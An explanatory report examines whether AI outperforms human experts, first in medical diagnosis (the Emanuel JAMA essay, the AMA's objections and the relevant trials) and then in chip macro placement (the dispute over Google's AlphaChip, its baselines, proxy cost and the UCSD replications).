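In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors generalized from studies like these. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they think AI already surpasses doctors at five kinds of work: gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. They also argue that once AI is better alone, a doctor who corrects its work tends to make the result worse. They predict that AI could be ready to do some medical work on its own by 2030. Two of the four have a financial interest: Neal Khosla runs the online clinic Curai Health, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

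The evidence about doctors who correct AI is mixed. Emanuel and his co-authors rely on an analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which adding a human lowered performance when the AI alone was better than the human alone. Margondai and colleagues caution that most of those experiments predate today's language models, many used much simpler systems, and the results varied widely. In the Google experiment, doctors who used the model did worse than the model alone, but in the Stanford trial, doctors who used the model did about as well as it did alone.

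The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, objected on two grounds. Its chief executive, John Whyte, questioned the evidence. *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (Landymore, 2026) reports his complaints that some of the studies were simulations instead of blinded experiments, and that a study of patients using chatbots contradicted the essay. Whyte also said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that he didn't think simply performing a diagnostic test was the practice of medicine.

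The objection to simulations is partly right, but a simulation can be blinded. One of the essay's main examples was AMIE, a Google system that interviewed actors playing patients in 159 simulated consultations. Specialist doctors, who did not know which interviews were AMIE's, rated it favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the human doctors. A bigger weakness is that everyone communicated by typing, which is normal for a chatbot but unusual for doctors and their patients.

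The AMA's formal statements are mostly about the role of doctors. In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework it released within days of the essay, the AMA accepts that doctors need not keep every task they now perform, but insists that they remain responsible for judgment and for patients' trust. The framework does not discuss the essay or any test results.

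On 30 September the AMA and five other physician groups issued a joint statement objecting to the portrayal of AI as inherently better informed than doctors, because such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients’ trust" (Littrell 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). The statement named no one, but it came a day after the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country. The groups may be right about the effect on trust, but that would not make a claim about diagnostic accuracy false.

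Emanuel concedes part of the objection to the evidence, telling Southwick (2026) in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical situations. He attributes this to the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. The cardiologist Eric Topol, whom Southwick also cites, considers the claim unproven because real-world studies are lacking.

### When people use the systems

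The chatbot study that Whyte cited appears to be an experiment by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants could consult one of three chatbots, and the rest could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

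When the chatbots received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who didn't use them. Some users left out important details, and some ignored a correct suggestion. Researchers run uplift studies in biology because of the same gap between a model's own score and what people achieve with it. These studies compare people who have a model's help with people who do not.

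Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler objected that participants in the Oxford experiment were describing someone else's illness. They were replying to another doctor, Robert Wachter, who had also cited the experiment and who published their reply in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). One description in the experiment mentioned the worst headache of the patient's life, but a participant told the chatbot about a bad headache. Emanuel and Baker-Butler argued that a real patient would have said it was the worst.

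The participants were reading about somebody else, which is a fair objection to the 34.5%. But it doesn't explain why the chatbots gave no advantage, because the people without chatbots were also reading about somebody else and did at least as well. Real patients know how much pain they are in, but may not know which of their other symptoms matter. The chatbots were models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

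Emanuel and Baker-Butler put more weight on Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 real visits to an online clinic. An AI system questioned each patient by chat and recommended treatment, then a doctor saw the patient and made the decision. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher than the doctors'. Emanuel and Baker-Butler stress that the doctors had access to the AI's recommendations and still did worse, but Zeltzer and colleagues did not know whether the doctors had looked at them. The study also covered only a few common kinds of complaint, and only visits in which the system was confident enough to make a recommendation. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, which could have influenced their ratings.

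### What a fair comparison requires

A written case has a known answer, and someone has already asked the right questions and removed most of the irrelevant facts. A real patient with heart trouble may complain only of indigestion and forget to mention a drug, and the doctor may have to act before the test results arrive. A correct diagnosis helps only if the patient gets and follows suitable treatment.

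AI can also have an advantage in real care that has little to do with how well it reasons. In a 2023 randomised trial that Emanuel and his co-authors cite, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice assistant reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under ordinary care. The assistant could change the dose between appointments, which probably mattered more than any difference in judgment.

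A fair test of AI against doctors would randomly assign real patients to one or the other. The doctors should have their usual references and colleagues. A third group of patients should see doctors who use the AI, which is necessary to test the claim that doctors make its results worse. Reviewers who do not know which group each patient was in should count missed emergencies and needless tests as well as correct diagnoses. For safety, a doctor would have to be able to take over from the AI, and the researchers would have to decide in advance how to count patients when that happens.

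A trial has to be large to detect a reduction in serious diagnostic errors. If doctors make such errors in 5% of visits, a trial needs about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 2.5%, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a reduction to 4%, it needs about 6,700 in each group. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors get a diagnosis wrong, though Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite research that puts wrong diagnoses at about 12 million a year.

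In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening, investigators randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with an AI program that decided which scans needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. In 2025 they reported finding 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with radiologists doing 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

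Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The investigators also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings. In 2026 they reported 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These results support using the program to help radiologists, but the trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone.

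## Chip floorplanning: the claim and the first tests, 2020 to 2023

A chip layout is easier to score than a medical diagnosis, because engineers can measure how much power the chip uses and how fast it runs. In April 2020 Google researchers announced a program that lays out parts of a chip in under six hours. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2020) described the results as superhuman or comparable to human work. The claim appeared in *Nature* in 2021 and led to a dispute inside Google, a dismissal and a lawsuit. Critics mostly asked whether Google had compared its program with strong enough alternatives, which was hard to check because Google kept most of the chip designs and some of the code secret.

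### Placing the parts of a chip

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a computing unit. A block can contain millions of standard cells, tiny circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. It can also contain up to a few hundred macros, much larger components that are usually memory. A netlist records which components the wires must connect, but not where to place them.

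Macro placement means choosing a position for every macro so that none overlap and the standard cells and wires fit well around them. Software can place standard cells fairly well because they are small enough to treat as points. Macros are too big for that, and a badly placed one can force hundreds of wires to go around it.

Designers judge the finished block mainly by its power, timing and area. Timing means whether signals arrive before the deadline set by the chip's clock. Worst negative slack measures how late the latest signal arrives, and total negative slack adds up the lateness across the block. Long wires tend to slow signals down and use more power. Designers also watch congestion, because if too many wires have to cross the same spot, some will not fit.

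Nobody knows the exact length of the wires until software has routed them all, so programs use a quick estimate called half-perimeter wirelength. For each group of pins (connection points) that a wire must join, the program draws the smallest upright rectangle around the pins and adds its width to its height. *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) gives the formula:

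HPWL = (max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*)

Suppose a wire has to join three pins at (0,0), (3,4) and (5,1). The *x* values run from 0 to 5 and the *y* values from 0 to 4, so the half-perimeter wirelength is 5 + 4 = 9. Wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, and a wire of length 9 can join these pins by branching at (3,1), which is 4 units from the first pin, 3 from the second and 2 from the third. With more pins, the real wire is often longer than the half-perimeter estimate.

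### How Google's program works

The program uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the *Nature* paper, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) compare macro placement to a game in which the board and the pieces change every time.

The program first groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block into a grid, averaging about 30 rows and 30 columns. It then places the macros one at a time, largest first, each at the centre of a grid cell. A neural network called the policy gives every grid cell a probability. The program rules out grid cells that are too crowded and picks one of the rest at random, weighted by those probabilities.

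Once all the macros are in place, a force-directed method positions the clusters of standard cells. It treats the wires as springs that pull connected components together, and it pushes overlapping components apart.

Only then does the program score the layout. A commercial design tool can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout, and the policy needs tens of thousands of scored layouts to learn from. The program therefore uses a proxy measure that it can calculate almost instantly. In the outside tests described below, the formula was:

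proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Wirelength here is the average half-perimeter wirelength, scaled to the size of the block. Density measures how full the fullest grid cells are, and congestion measures how much of the available wiring space the busiest grid cells use. The reward is the negative of the proxy cost. The program adjusts the policy to make choices that led to higher rewards more likely, then clears the grid and starts again.

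The proxy cost depends heavily on the weights given to density and congestion. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, ran the program several times on one design and got averages of 0.105 for wirelength, 0.525 for density and 0.949 for congestion. With the weights of 0.5 that Google engineers recommended, the proxy cost is 0.105 + 0.263 + 0.475, or about 0.84, and wirelength makes up only an eighth of it. The *Nature* paper gives both weights as 0.01, which would make wirelength almost nine-tenths of the cost of the same layouts. A reader who had only the paper would therefore have built a program with a very different goal. Google's released code used a third setting.

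Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained the policy for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, to give it something like a designer's experience. They then trained it for up to six hours on each of five TPU blocks that were not among the 20. In their tests, a pre-trained policy did better after 12 hours of training on a new block than one trained from scratch did after 24.

For the final comparison, they fixed the macros in place and had a commercial tool position the standard cells and report the power, timing, area and wirelength.

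### What Google claimed and reported

The *Nature* paper claims that in under six hours the program produces layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The six hours exclude pre-training, which Google had to do only once for all five blocks. The human baseline was the production design of the previous TPU, which engineers had refined over several months.

The table compares the human design with the program's on each block. The human figure comes first in each pair, and lower is better throughout.

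| Block | Worst negative slack (trillionths of a second) | Total negative slack (billionths of a second) | Power (watts) | Wirelength (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 3.74 / 3.59 | 51.12 / 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170 | 3.56 / 3.13 | 62.92 / 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 20.74 / 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 2.17 / 2.21 | 29.16 / 28.50 |
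| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141 | 3.23 / 3.28 | 37.99 / 36.59 |

The program did better on worst negative slack in all five blocks. Its largest savings were in block 2, where its layout used 12% less power and 16% less area. In the other four blocks, area differed by less than 1% and power by 4% or less, which can reasonably be called comparable. But the program's total negative slack was higher on three of the five blocks, by 73% on block 2 and 45% on block 5. "Superior or comparable" is a generous description of those results, although every layout met the limits that Mirhoseini and colleagues considered necessary for a usable chip.

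The human baseline also has gaps. The TPU team supplied its own figures, possibly from a slightly different version of the commercial tool. The paper does not describe the engineers' experience or how long they spent on each block. The engineers were designing a product and may have stopped once a block met its requirements, while the program kept optimizing.

Mirhoseini and colleagues also compared the program with two rival methods. One of them, RePlAce, from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), treats components as electric charges that repel one another and moves them all at once. It took less than an hour on a single processor, but its layouts for three of the five blocks missed the timing or congestion limits by too much to be usable. However, its wirelength was lower than the Google program's on three blocks, by as much as 13%.

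The other rival was simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s named after the slow cooling of hot metal. It starts with any layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It always keeps a change that lowers the cost, and it sometimes keeps one that raises it, because a layout may have to get worse before it can improve. The probability of keeping such a change is e^(−*d*/*t*), where *d* is the increase in cost and *t* is a number called the temperature. If a swap raises the cost by 0.001, the method keeps it 37% of the time at a temperature of 0.001, but only 0.7% of the time at 0.0002. The temperature falls during the run, so the method explores widely at first and accepts almost only improvements by the end.

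Mirhoseini and colleagues ran 80 versions of simulated annealing with different settings for 18 hours and kept the best layout for each block. On average, these layouts had 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than the Google program's. Both figures are based on the quick estimates from the proxy cost. The paper gives no final power or timing figures for simulated annealing.

By the paper's count, simulated annealing used 2,880 processor-hours, more than the 1,920 the program used in its six hours of practice. The program's figure leaves out pre-training, which comes to about 19,200 processor-hours on the same basis. That omission is fair if Google uses the trained policy on many blocks, but less fair for a company that wants to lay out only a few.

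Google also used the program's layouts in a TPU it sent for manufacture. That is good evidence that the layouts were usable, but it does not show that another method would have done worse. Google's engineers reduced the wirelength of those layouts by about 1% with a final round of simulated annealing.

All the final comparisons used Google's secret blocks. Chip researchers normally test a new method on public designs, so that anyone can compare results. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google Faces Internal Battle Over Research on AI to Speed Chip Design*, a Reuters report from May 2022, quotes Patrick Madden of Binghamton University, who said he had never seen another paper in the field without a good comparison point. At least one of *Nature*'s reviewers had asked for results on public designs. Google told Reuters that the comparison with people was more relevant and that software licences had kept it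 from mentioning other tests.

### The dispute inside Google

Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google with a doctorate in chip-design software, led a team whose job included judging whether the program had commercial uses. He gives his account in a court filing, *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023). A judge allowed the lawsuit to proceed in July 2023, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023).

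Chatterjee says his team found mixed results in the summer of 2020, with commercial programs competitive with Google's. He alleges that the Google researchers adjusted their own program for each design but ran the commercial ones on default settings. More than a third of the runs of a commercial program from Cadence, a design-software company, failed to finish. Chatterjee says the researchers counted these as wins for Google's program instead of checking whether they had installed Cadence's properly. These are one side's allegations. The *Nature* paper did not compare Google's program with any commercial program that places macros automatically.

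Chatterjee and several colleagues described their own tests in a draft, "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement", which someone posted anonymously online in March 2022. TILOS, a US research institute, lists six authors, including Chatterjee, S. Bae and Igor Markov. Markov's later article, the source of the wirelength formula above, contains the fullest published description of the draft. He is describing his own work, but two Google employees confirmed to Reuters that the draft was authentic, and the Reuters summary of its main findings matches his.

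The draft used 20 of Google's TPU blocks and 17 public circuits that IBM had designed. It improved simulated annealing by adding two kinds of move and choosing a better starting layout, and gave it the same computing power as Google's program. Markov reports that simulated annealing then usually reached a lower cost than Google's program, in less time. RePlAce also did better than Google's program on the public circuits. The draft ran RePlAce on the individual components, as its designers intended, whereas Mirhoseini and colleagues had given it clusters, which they said improved its results.

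On the public circuits, Google's program produced layouts with roughly 20% more half-perimeter wirelength than the older methods. In one case its wirelength was 60% more than RePlAce's, partly because the coarse grid had spread small macros too far apart. However, these circuits date from 2004, and the largest has about 210,000 standard cells, compared with millions in a TPU block. The draft's tests also relied on the published description of Google's program, which omitted a step that Cheng and colleagues later found to reduce wirelength by 7% to 10% on one design. The tests on 20 TPU blocks would answer the objection that the circuits are old and small, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

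Google refused to publish the draft. Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings (updated)* reports that an internal resolution committee had rejected it. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at Google Research, said Google had rigorously investigated the draft's technical claims and that the draft "did not meet our standards for publication", according to TechStory. He did not say what was wrong with it. He also wrote on Twitter that others had independently replicated the *Nature* work. Markov says the only openly claimed independent reproduction came from UCSD that autumn.

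Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022, soon after it refused to publish the draft, and said only that it had done so "with cause". Anna Goldie, who shared lead authorship of the *Nature* paper with Azalia Mirhoseini, told the *New York Times* that he had harassed them both for years by spreading misinformation about them. Chatterjee's lawyer denied to Reuters that he had done this or leaked the draft, and said he had always wanted openness about the science. In his complaint, Chatterjee says that Google dismissed him after he said he would take his concerns about fraud to the chief executive and the board. He believed that the claims could mislead shareholders and a company negotiating a cloud-computing contract worth about $120 million.

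The two sides may partly be describing the same conduct, since repeated accusations of fraud can look like harassment to the accused and like whistleblowing to the accuser. The reasons for the dismissal are little evidence of how well the program places macros, which people outside Google needed to test.

### The first outside test

Andrew Kahng of UCSD had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written an admiring commentary in the same issue. He wrote that the results could "seem magical" to people who had worked in the field for years, according to Communications of the ACM (2023), and he expected others to replicate them. In March 2023 he presented a study with Chung-Kuan Cheng and three other colleagues at the International Symposium on Physical Design, a conference on chip layout. Cheng and Kahng had some interest in the outcome because they had helped create RePlAce, one of the tools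 Google had compared its method with, but they published their test scripts and most of their designs.

Google released a version of its program, Circuit Training, in January 2022. The release did not include the TPU blocks, the pre-training code, the simulated annealing program, or a tool for converting chip designs into the format Circuit Training required. Google provided two central parts, the force-directed placement and the proxy cost calculation, only as compiled software, so outsiders could not read their code.

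Cheng and colleagues worked out how those two parts behaved and rebuilt them. They also wrote their own version of simulated annealing, based on the "Stronger Baselines" draft. Google engineers answered their questions for months. They found that the released code differed from the *Nature* paper in several ways besides the weights. Most importantly, the code started from a rough placement of all the components, which came from a commercial tool. The paper had not mentioned this. Cheng and colleagues supplied such a placement in their main tests.

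To rule out a mistake by the UCSD team, Google engineers ran the program on their own computers, using one of the team's designs. The program learned at about the same rate as in the UCSD runs and produced similar final layouts. This was strong evidence that the UCSD team was running the released program properly, but not that the released program was as good as the one Google had used for *Nature*.

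The main tests used three public designs. Ariane is a processor with 133 macros, BlackParrot is a four-core processor with 220, and MemPool is a group of processors with 324. Cheng and colleagues laid out each design for a 45-nanometre and a 12-nanometre manufacturing process, which gave six cases. The rivals were simulated annealing, RePlAce, Cadence's commercial program, Nvidia's AutoDMP, and human experts from IBM, ETH Zurich and UCSD. The *Nature* paper had reported measurements taken before detailed routing, but Cheng and colleagues measured every layout after all the wires were in place.

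The table gives routed wire length as a percentage of the length with Google's program, so a figure below 100 means the rival did better.

| Design and process | Human experts | Cadence's program | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 96 | 83 | 82 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 70 | 63 | 84 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 87 | 83 | 102 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 106 | 87 | 93 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 64 | 59 | 73 |
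| MemPool, 12 nm | 89 | 82 | 99 |

AutoDMP also used less wire than Google's program in all six cases. Other measures were less one-sided. Google's program had a lower total negative slack than simulated annealing in four cases and than Cadence's program in three. It also did better than the human layout of the 45-nanometre Ariane on everything except wirelength. People did better overall on BlackParrot and MemPool, which are larger and appear to be harder. When Cheng and colleagues randomly swapped macros of the same size, the wires became 16% longer on Ariane and 34% longer on BlackParrot, and the design software could not finish MemPool. Ariane was the only example design in Google's release.

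The human baseline in this study is also limited, with one layout for each case. Still, a method that matches experts in general should match the few who volunteered, and it fell short of them on the harder designs.

Simulated annealing reached a lower proxy cost than Google's program in four of the six cases, while Google's program did better on both versions of MemPool. Simulated annealing also beat Google's program on all 17 of the public IBM circuits, where RePlAce did better still. The comparison with simulated annealing is especially relevant because both methods were designed to minimise the same formula. Cheng and colleagues repeated it on two of the circuits with the weights from the *Nature* paper and with the defaults in Google's code, and simulated annealing did better each time. Its results also varied much less from run to run, but each was the best of 320 parallel attempts,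 which would make any method look steadier.

A lower proxy cost did not reliably mean a better chip. Cheng and colleagues took 15 of the Google program's layouts for Ariane, all with fairly low proxy costs, and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their ranking by each final measure. For power, the reported rank correlation was 0.048. This means that the layout with the lower proxy cost used less power in about 55 of the 105 possible pairs and more in about 50, which is close to guessing. Proxy cost predicted the length of the routed wires somewhat better, with the two rankings agreeing on about 66 pairs and disagreeing on about 39. Fifteen layouts of one design are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the proxy may still be useful for rejecting very bad layouts. But small differences in proxy cost, such as those between two good methods, are weak evidence of which chip will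 be better.

The largest gap in the study was the lack of pre-training. Cheng and colleagues trained the program from scratch on every design because Google had not released the 20 TPU blocks or the code to pre-train on them. Goldie and Mirhoseini objected in a statement four days before Kahng's presentation, and *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) later argued that the study had not run the method described in *Nature*. The "Stronger Baselines" team could pre-train with Google's internal code, and according to Markov they found that pre-training made little difference.

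## Chip floorplanning: objections, new tests and official decisions, 2023 to 2026

In a 2023 study by Cheng, Kahng and three colleagues, Google's program mostly lost to older methods. Google's researchers rejected the study, chiefly because it left out pre-training. Since then, the UCSD team has repeated its tests with a pre-trained version, *Nature* has investigated Google's original paper, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has begun to investigate an article by one of the critics. The two sides still disagree about whether the program, which Google named AlphaChip in September 2024, is better than older methods.

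### Google's objections to the 2023 study

Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, gave their fullest reply in November 2024, in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They compare testing the program without pre-training to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. They had earlier found that on Ariane, the public processor design, a policy trained from scratch took 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one could produce in six.

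The UCSD team also gave AlphaChip fewer resources than Google had. AlphaChip learns from experience collectors, processes that lay out the block repeatedly and send back the results. The team ran 26 of these to Google's 512, and used 8 graphics processors (GPUs) to Google's 16. On the four test cases with published training curves, it stopped training after 160,000 to 350,000 steps, before the curves had levelled off. The team also used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, whereas Google's chips use processes below 7 nanometres, in which wiring becomes congested at lower densities. Goldie and colleagues think the weights in the proxy cost needed adjusting for the older processes.

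They also dispute that Google's engineers had validated the study. They say the engineers only confirmed that they could train the program from scratch on a single design, and had warned the UCSD team about the low computing power and the weights.

These differences are real, and the missing pre-training could well have changed the result. The UCSD team had said that Google's release did not allow pre-training. Goldie and colleagues reply that the code always supported it, because pre-training only means running the program on several designs. Even if so, a team with three public designs to test on has few left to train on. The UCSD team was not fully open either. Goldie and colleagues say they asked it more than ten times for the netlists behind its 45-nanometre results and never got them.

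### A blind comparison inside Google

Goldie and colleagues also describe a test from May 2020 that Google had kept private. It compared AlphaChip with human experts and two leading commercial tools on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked its layouts by their final measurements, without knowing which method had produced each layout. A panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings.

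AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Leaving out ties, if AlphaChip and the first tool were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so that result is borderline. For the second tool, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1 would occur by chance only about 0.05% of the time, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

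This blind comparison is probably the best evidence for AlphaChip that Google has described, since the judges could not favour it on purpose. But hiding the methods' names did not ensure that Google's researchers had set up each method properly. If they ran the commercial tools as carelessly as Chatterjee alleges, the judges would not have noticed.

The comparison with human experts is also vague. Goldie and colleagues say AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by the experts, but they do not say how often it beat them, the figure needed to support a superhuman claim. They explain that standard licences forbid public comparisons with commercial tools. Cadence has since allowed the UCSD team to publish its scripts, and the team's papers include results for Cadence's program.

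### Layouts in Google's own chips

Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of its TPUs. According to Goldie and colleagues, the company sent 10 AlphaChip layouts for manufacture in the TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 in the v5p in September 2021 and 25 in the Trillium TPU in October 2022. It adopted another 7 for Axion, a data-centre processor, in March 2024. They say AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each new TPU. MediaTek, a large chip company, has said it extended AlphaChip for its most advanced chips.

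Google's continued use of AlphaChip is some evidence that its layouts were better than the alternatives its engineers considered, but not that they were better than what other tools could have produced. Suppose engineers lay out a block by hand with 30 metres of wire, AlphaChip does it with 28, and a commercial tool they didn't try would have used 26. The engineers would be right to use AlphaChip's layout, even though the commercial tool would have done better.

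Igor Markov, in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, suggests that Google may be using its own method even though it is inferior, in blocks that do not limit the chip's speed, a practice known as dogfooding. Goldie and colleagues call the idea absurd because Google cares far more about a multibillion-dollar chip project than about a research paper. They add that they had to work for a long time to earn the TPU team's trust in their layouts. Their reply is a convincing argument that Google would not knowingly use bad layouts.

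Markov also offers a more ordinary explanation. He reads a 2022 paper by Google researchers as showing that pre-training improves a layout only when the practice designs are earlier versions of the same block. Engineers revise blocks many times, so AlphaChip could be useful inside Google and still do worse than other methods on an unfamiliar design.

### New tests with a pre-trained program

In August 2024 Google released a policy that it had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, which allowed the UCSD team to run the test that Goldie and colleagues had asked for. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. An IEEE journal on chip-design software accepted the paper in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review, which the 2023 study had not had.

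The team fine-tuned Google's policy, training it further on each design. It kept the Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool designs and added a 7-nanometre process to the two older processes, so that the three designs on three processes made nine cases. It allowed 400 rounds of training instead of 200, and normally retried a failed run at least twice before giving up.

It also raised the number of collectors from 26 to 256, still half of Google's 512, and still used 8 GPUs. Cheng and colleagues defend this with the same 2022 Google paper, which recommended the 8-GPU set-up and said that extra collectors make training faster. Their better argument is a check on Google's public example, a 7-nanometre Ariane. Google's best published run on it has a proxy cost of 0.787, where lower is better. The UCSD runs reached 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with pre-training, so a lack of computing power did not hold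 AlphaChip back, at least on a design of that size.

The table gives routed wire length as a percentage of the length with pre-trained AlphaChip, so a figure below 100 means less wire.

| Design and process | AlphaChip without pre-training | Human experts | Cadence's program | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 93 | 94 | 81 | 80 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 144 | 78 | 70 | 87 |
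| MemPool, 45 nm | 106 | 96 | 91 | 102 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 102 | 104 | 84 | 89 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 119 | 71 | 66 | 87 |
| MemPool, 12 nm | 111 | 93 | 86 | 102 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 101 | 116 | 83 | 87 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 128 | 73 | 69 | 82 |
| MemPool, 7 nm | failed | 90 | 85 | 99 |

Pre-training mattered more than the critics had thought, so Goldie and colleagues were right that the 2023 study had tested a weaker program. Without pre-training, AlphaChip used 19% to 44% more wire on BlackParrot and could not learn the 7-nanometre MemPool. The team also combined four copies of Google's Ariane into a design with 532 macros. Training from scratch failed on this design three times, but the pre-trained policy produced a layout with a low proxy cost.

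The stronger program still lost most of the comparisons. Cadence's tool used less wire than AlphaChip in all nine cases, and the human experts used less in seven. On BlackParrot and MemPool, the human layouts were better on power and both measures of timing in all six cases. They took up less area in five of the six, and the difference in the sixth was about 0.05%. AlphaChip did best against the human experts on Ariane, where it used less wire in two of the three cases, though the human layouts still had less total negative slack.

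Goldie and colleagues had also called it unfair to compare AlphaChip with commercial software released years after their method. The UCSD team therefore ran the 2019 version of Cadence's tool on the 7-nanometre Ariane. Its layout used 13% less wire than AlphaChip's.

The results against simulated annealing were closer, even though the team had improved the annealing. The improved version ran 80 copies at once and paused them nine times, each time keeping the eight layouts with the lowest proxy cost and continuing all 80 copies from those. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and used less wire in seven. AlphaChip had the lower proxy cost in the other three cases, all of them on MemPool, the design with by far the most standard cells. Cheng and colleagues also report that AlphaChip had less total negative slack in six cases, but their table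 shows only five.

Some of these wins are too small to be meaningful. On the 12-nanometre Ariane, annealing's cost was 0.692 and AlphaChip's was 0.695, a difference of 0.003. When the team repeated the annealing ten times on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the costs had a standard deviation of 0.010. But on BlackParrot, annealing led by roughly ten times that standard deviation or more.

AlphaChip needed far more computing than the other methods. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, it used 21,507 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and 2.6 for Cadence's program. These figures count a GPU as ten processors, as the *Nature* paper did. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, AlphaChip's run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing about $36. On the 532-macro design, AlphaChip took 189 hours, while annealing took 10 and produced a 12% lower estimated wirelength.

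Other tests did not support one of the 2023 criticisms. In the 2023 study, AlphaChip did better when it started with a commercial tool's rough placement. But on the 7-nanometre Ariane, layouts made without the tool's placement used 3% to 7% less wire. Goldie and colleagues had also found that leaving it out did no harm on a recent TPU block. The *Nature* paper should still have mentioned the step, but using it probably does not explain AlphaChip's results.

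Cheng and colleagues overstate their case when they claim to have left no gap in answering Google's objections, which they list in an appendix. Their 7-nanometre process is an academic one, not the one Google's manufacturer uses. Google's public Ariane design uses the manufacturer's process, but it comes without the timing data needed for a full comparison. Nobody outside Google can check how closely any public design resembles a TPU block.

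### A better score for a worse layout

On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, the pre-trained AlphaChip had a much lower proxy cost than the human expert. The three terms are wirelength, density and congestion:

AlphaChip: 0.066 + 0.5 × 0.755 + 0.5 × 1.053 = 0.970

Human expert: 0.054 + 0.5 × 1.158 + 0.5 × 1.260 = 1.263

The human layout's cost-function value was 30% higher than AlphaChip's. But after the design software had routed every wire, the human layout contained 25.9 metres of wire and AlphaChip's contained 33.2 metres. The human layout also used 2% less power, and its total negative slack was 322 billionths of a second, compared with 1,487 billionths for AlphaChip's.

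Density and congestion account for the human layout's entire disadvantage in the score, but neither did any visible harm, since both finished layouts met all the spacing and wiring rules of the manufacturing process. A program that learns from this scoring formula will avoid layouts like the human one even though they make a better chip.

Google's researchers could fairly blame the weights for the wrong ranking. With the *Nature* paper's weights of 0.01 each for density and congestion, the human layout would score 0.078 and AlphaChip's 0.084, which correctly ranks the human layout as better. Nobody knows how good a layout AlphaChip would have found if it had trained with those weights. On the 7-nanometre BlackParrot, the human layout also scores worse than AlphaChip's, at 1.186 to 0.908, despite using 27% less wire, so the age of the process is not the cause. Better weights might also help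 simulated annealing, which minimises the same formula.

Goldie and colleagues had objected to the 2023 finding that proxy cost barely predicts the final measurements, partly because it came from one 45-nanometre design. The new paper repeats the analysis with 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane. In a random pair, the layout with the lower proxy cost has less wire about 70% of the time, but less total negative slack only about 55% of the time.

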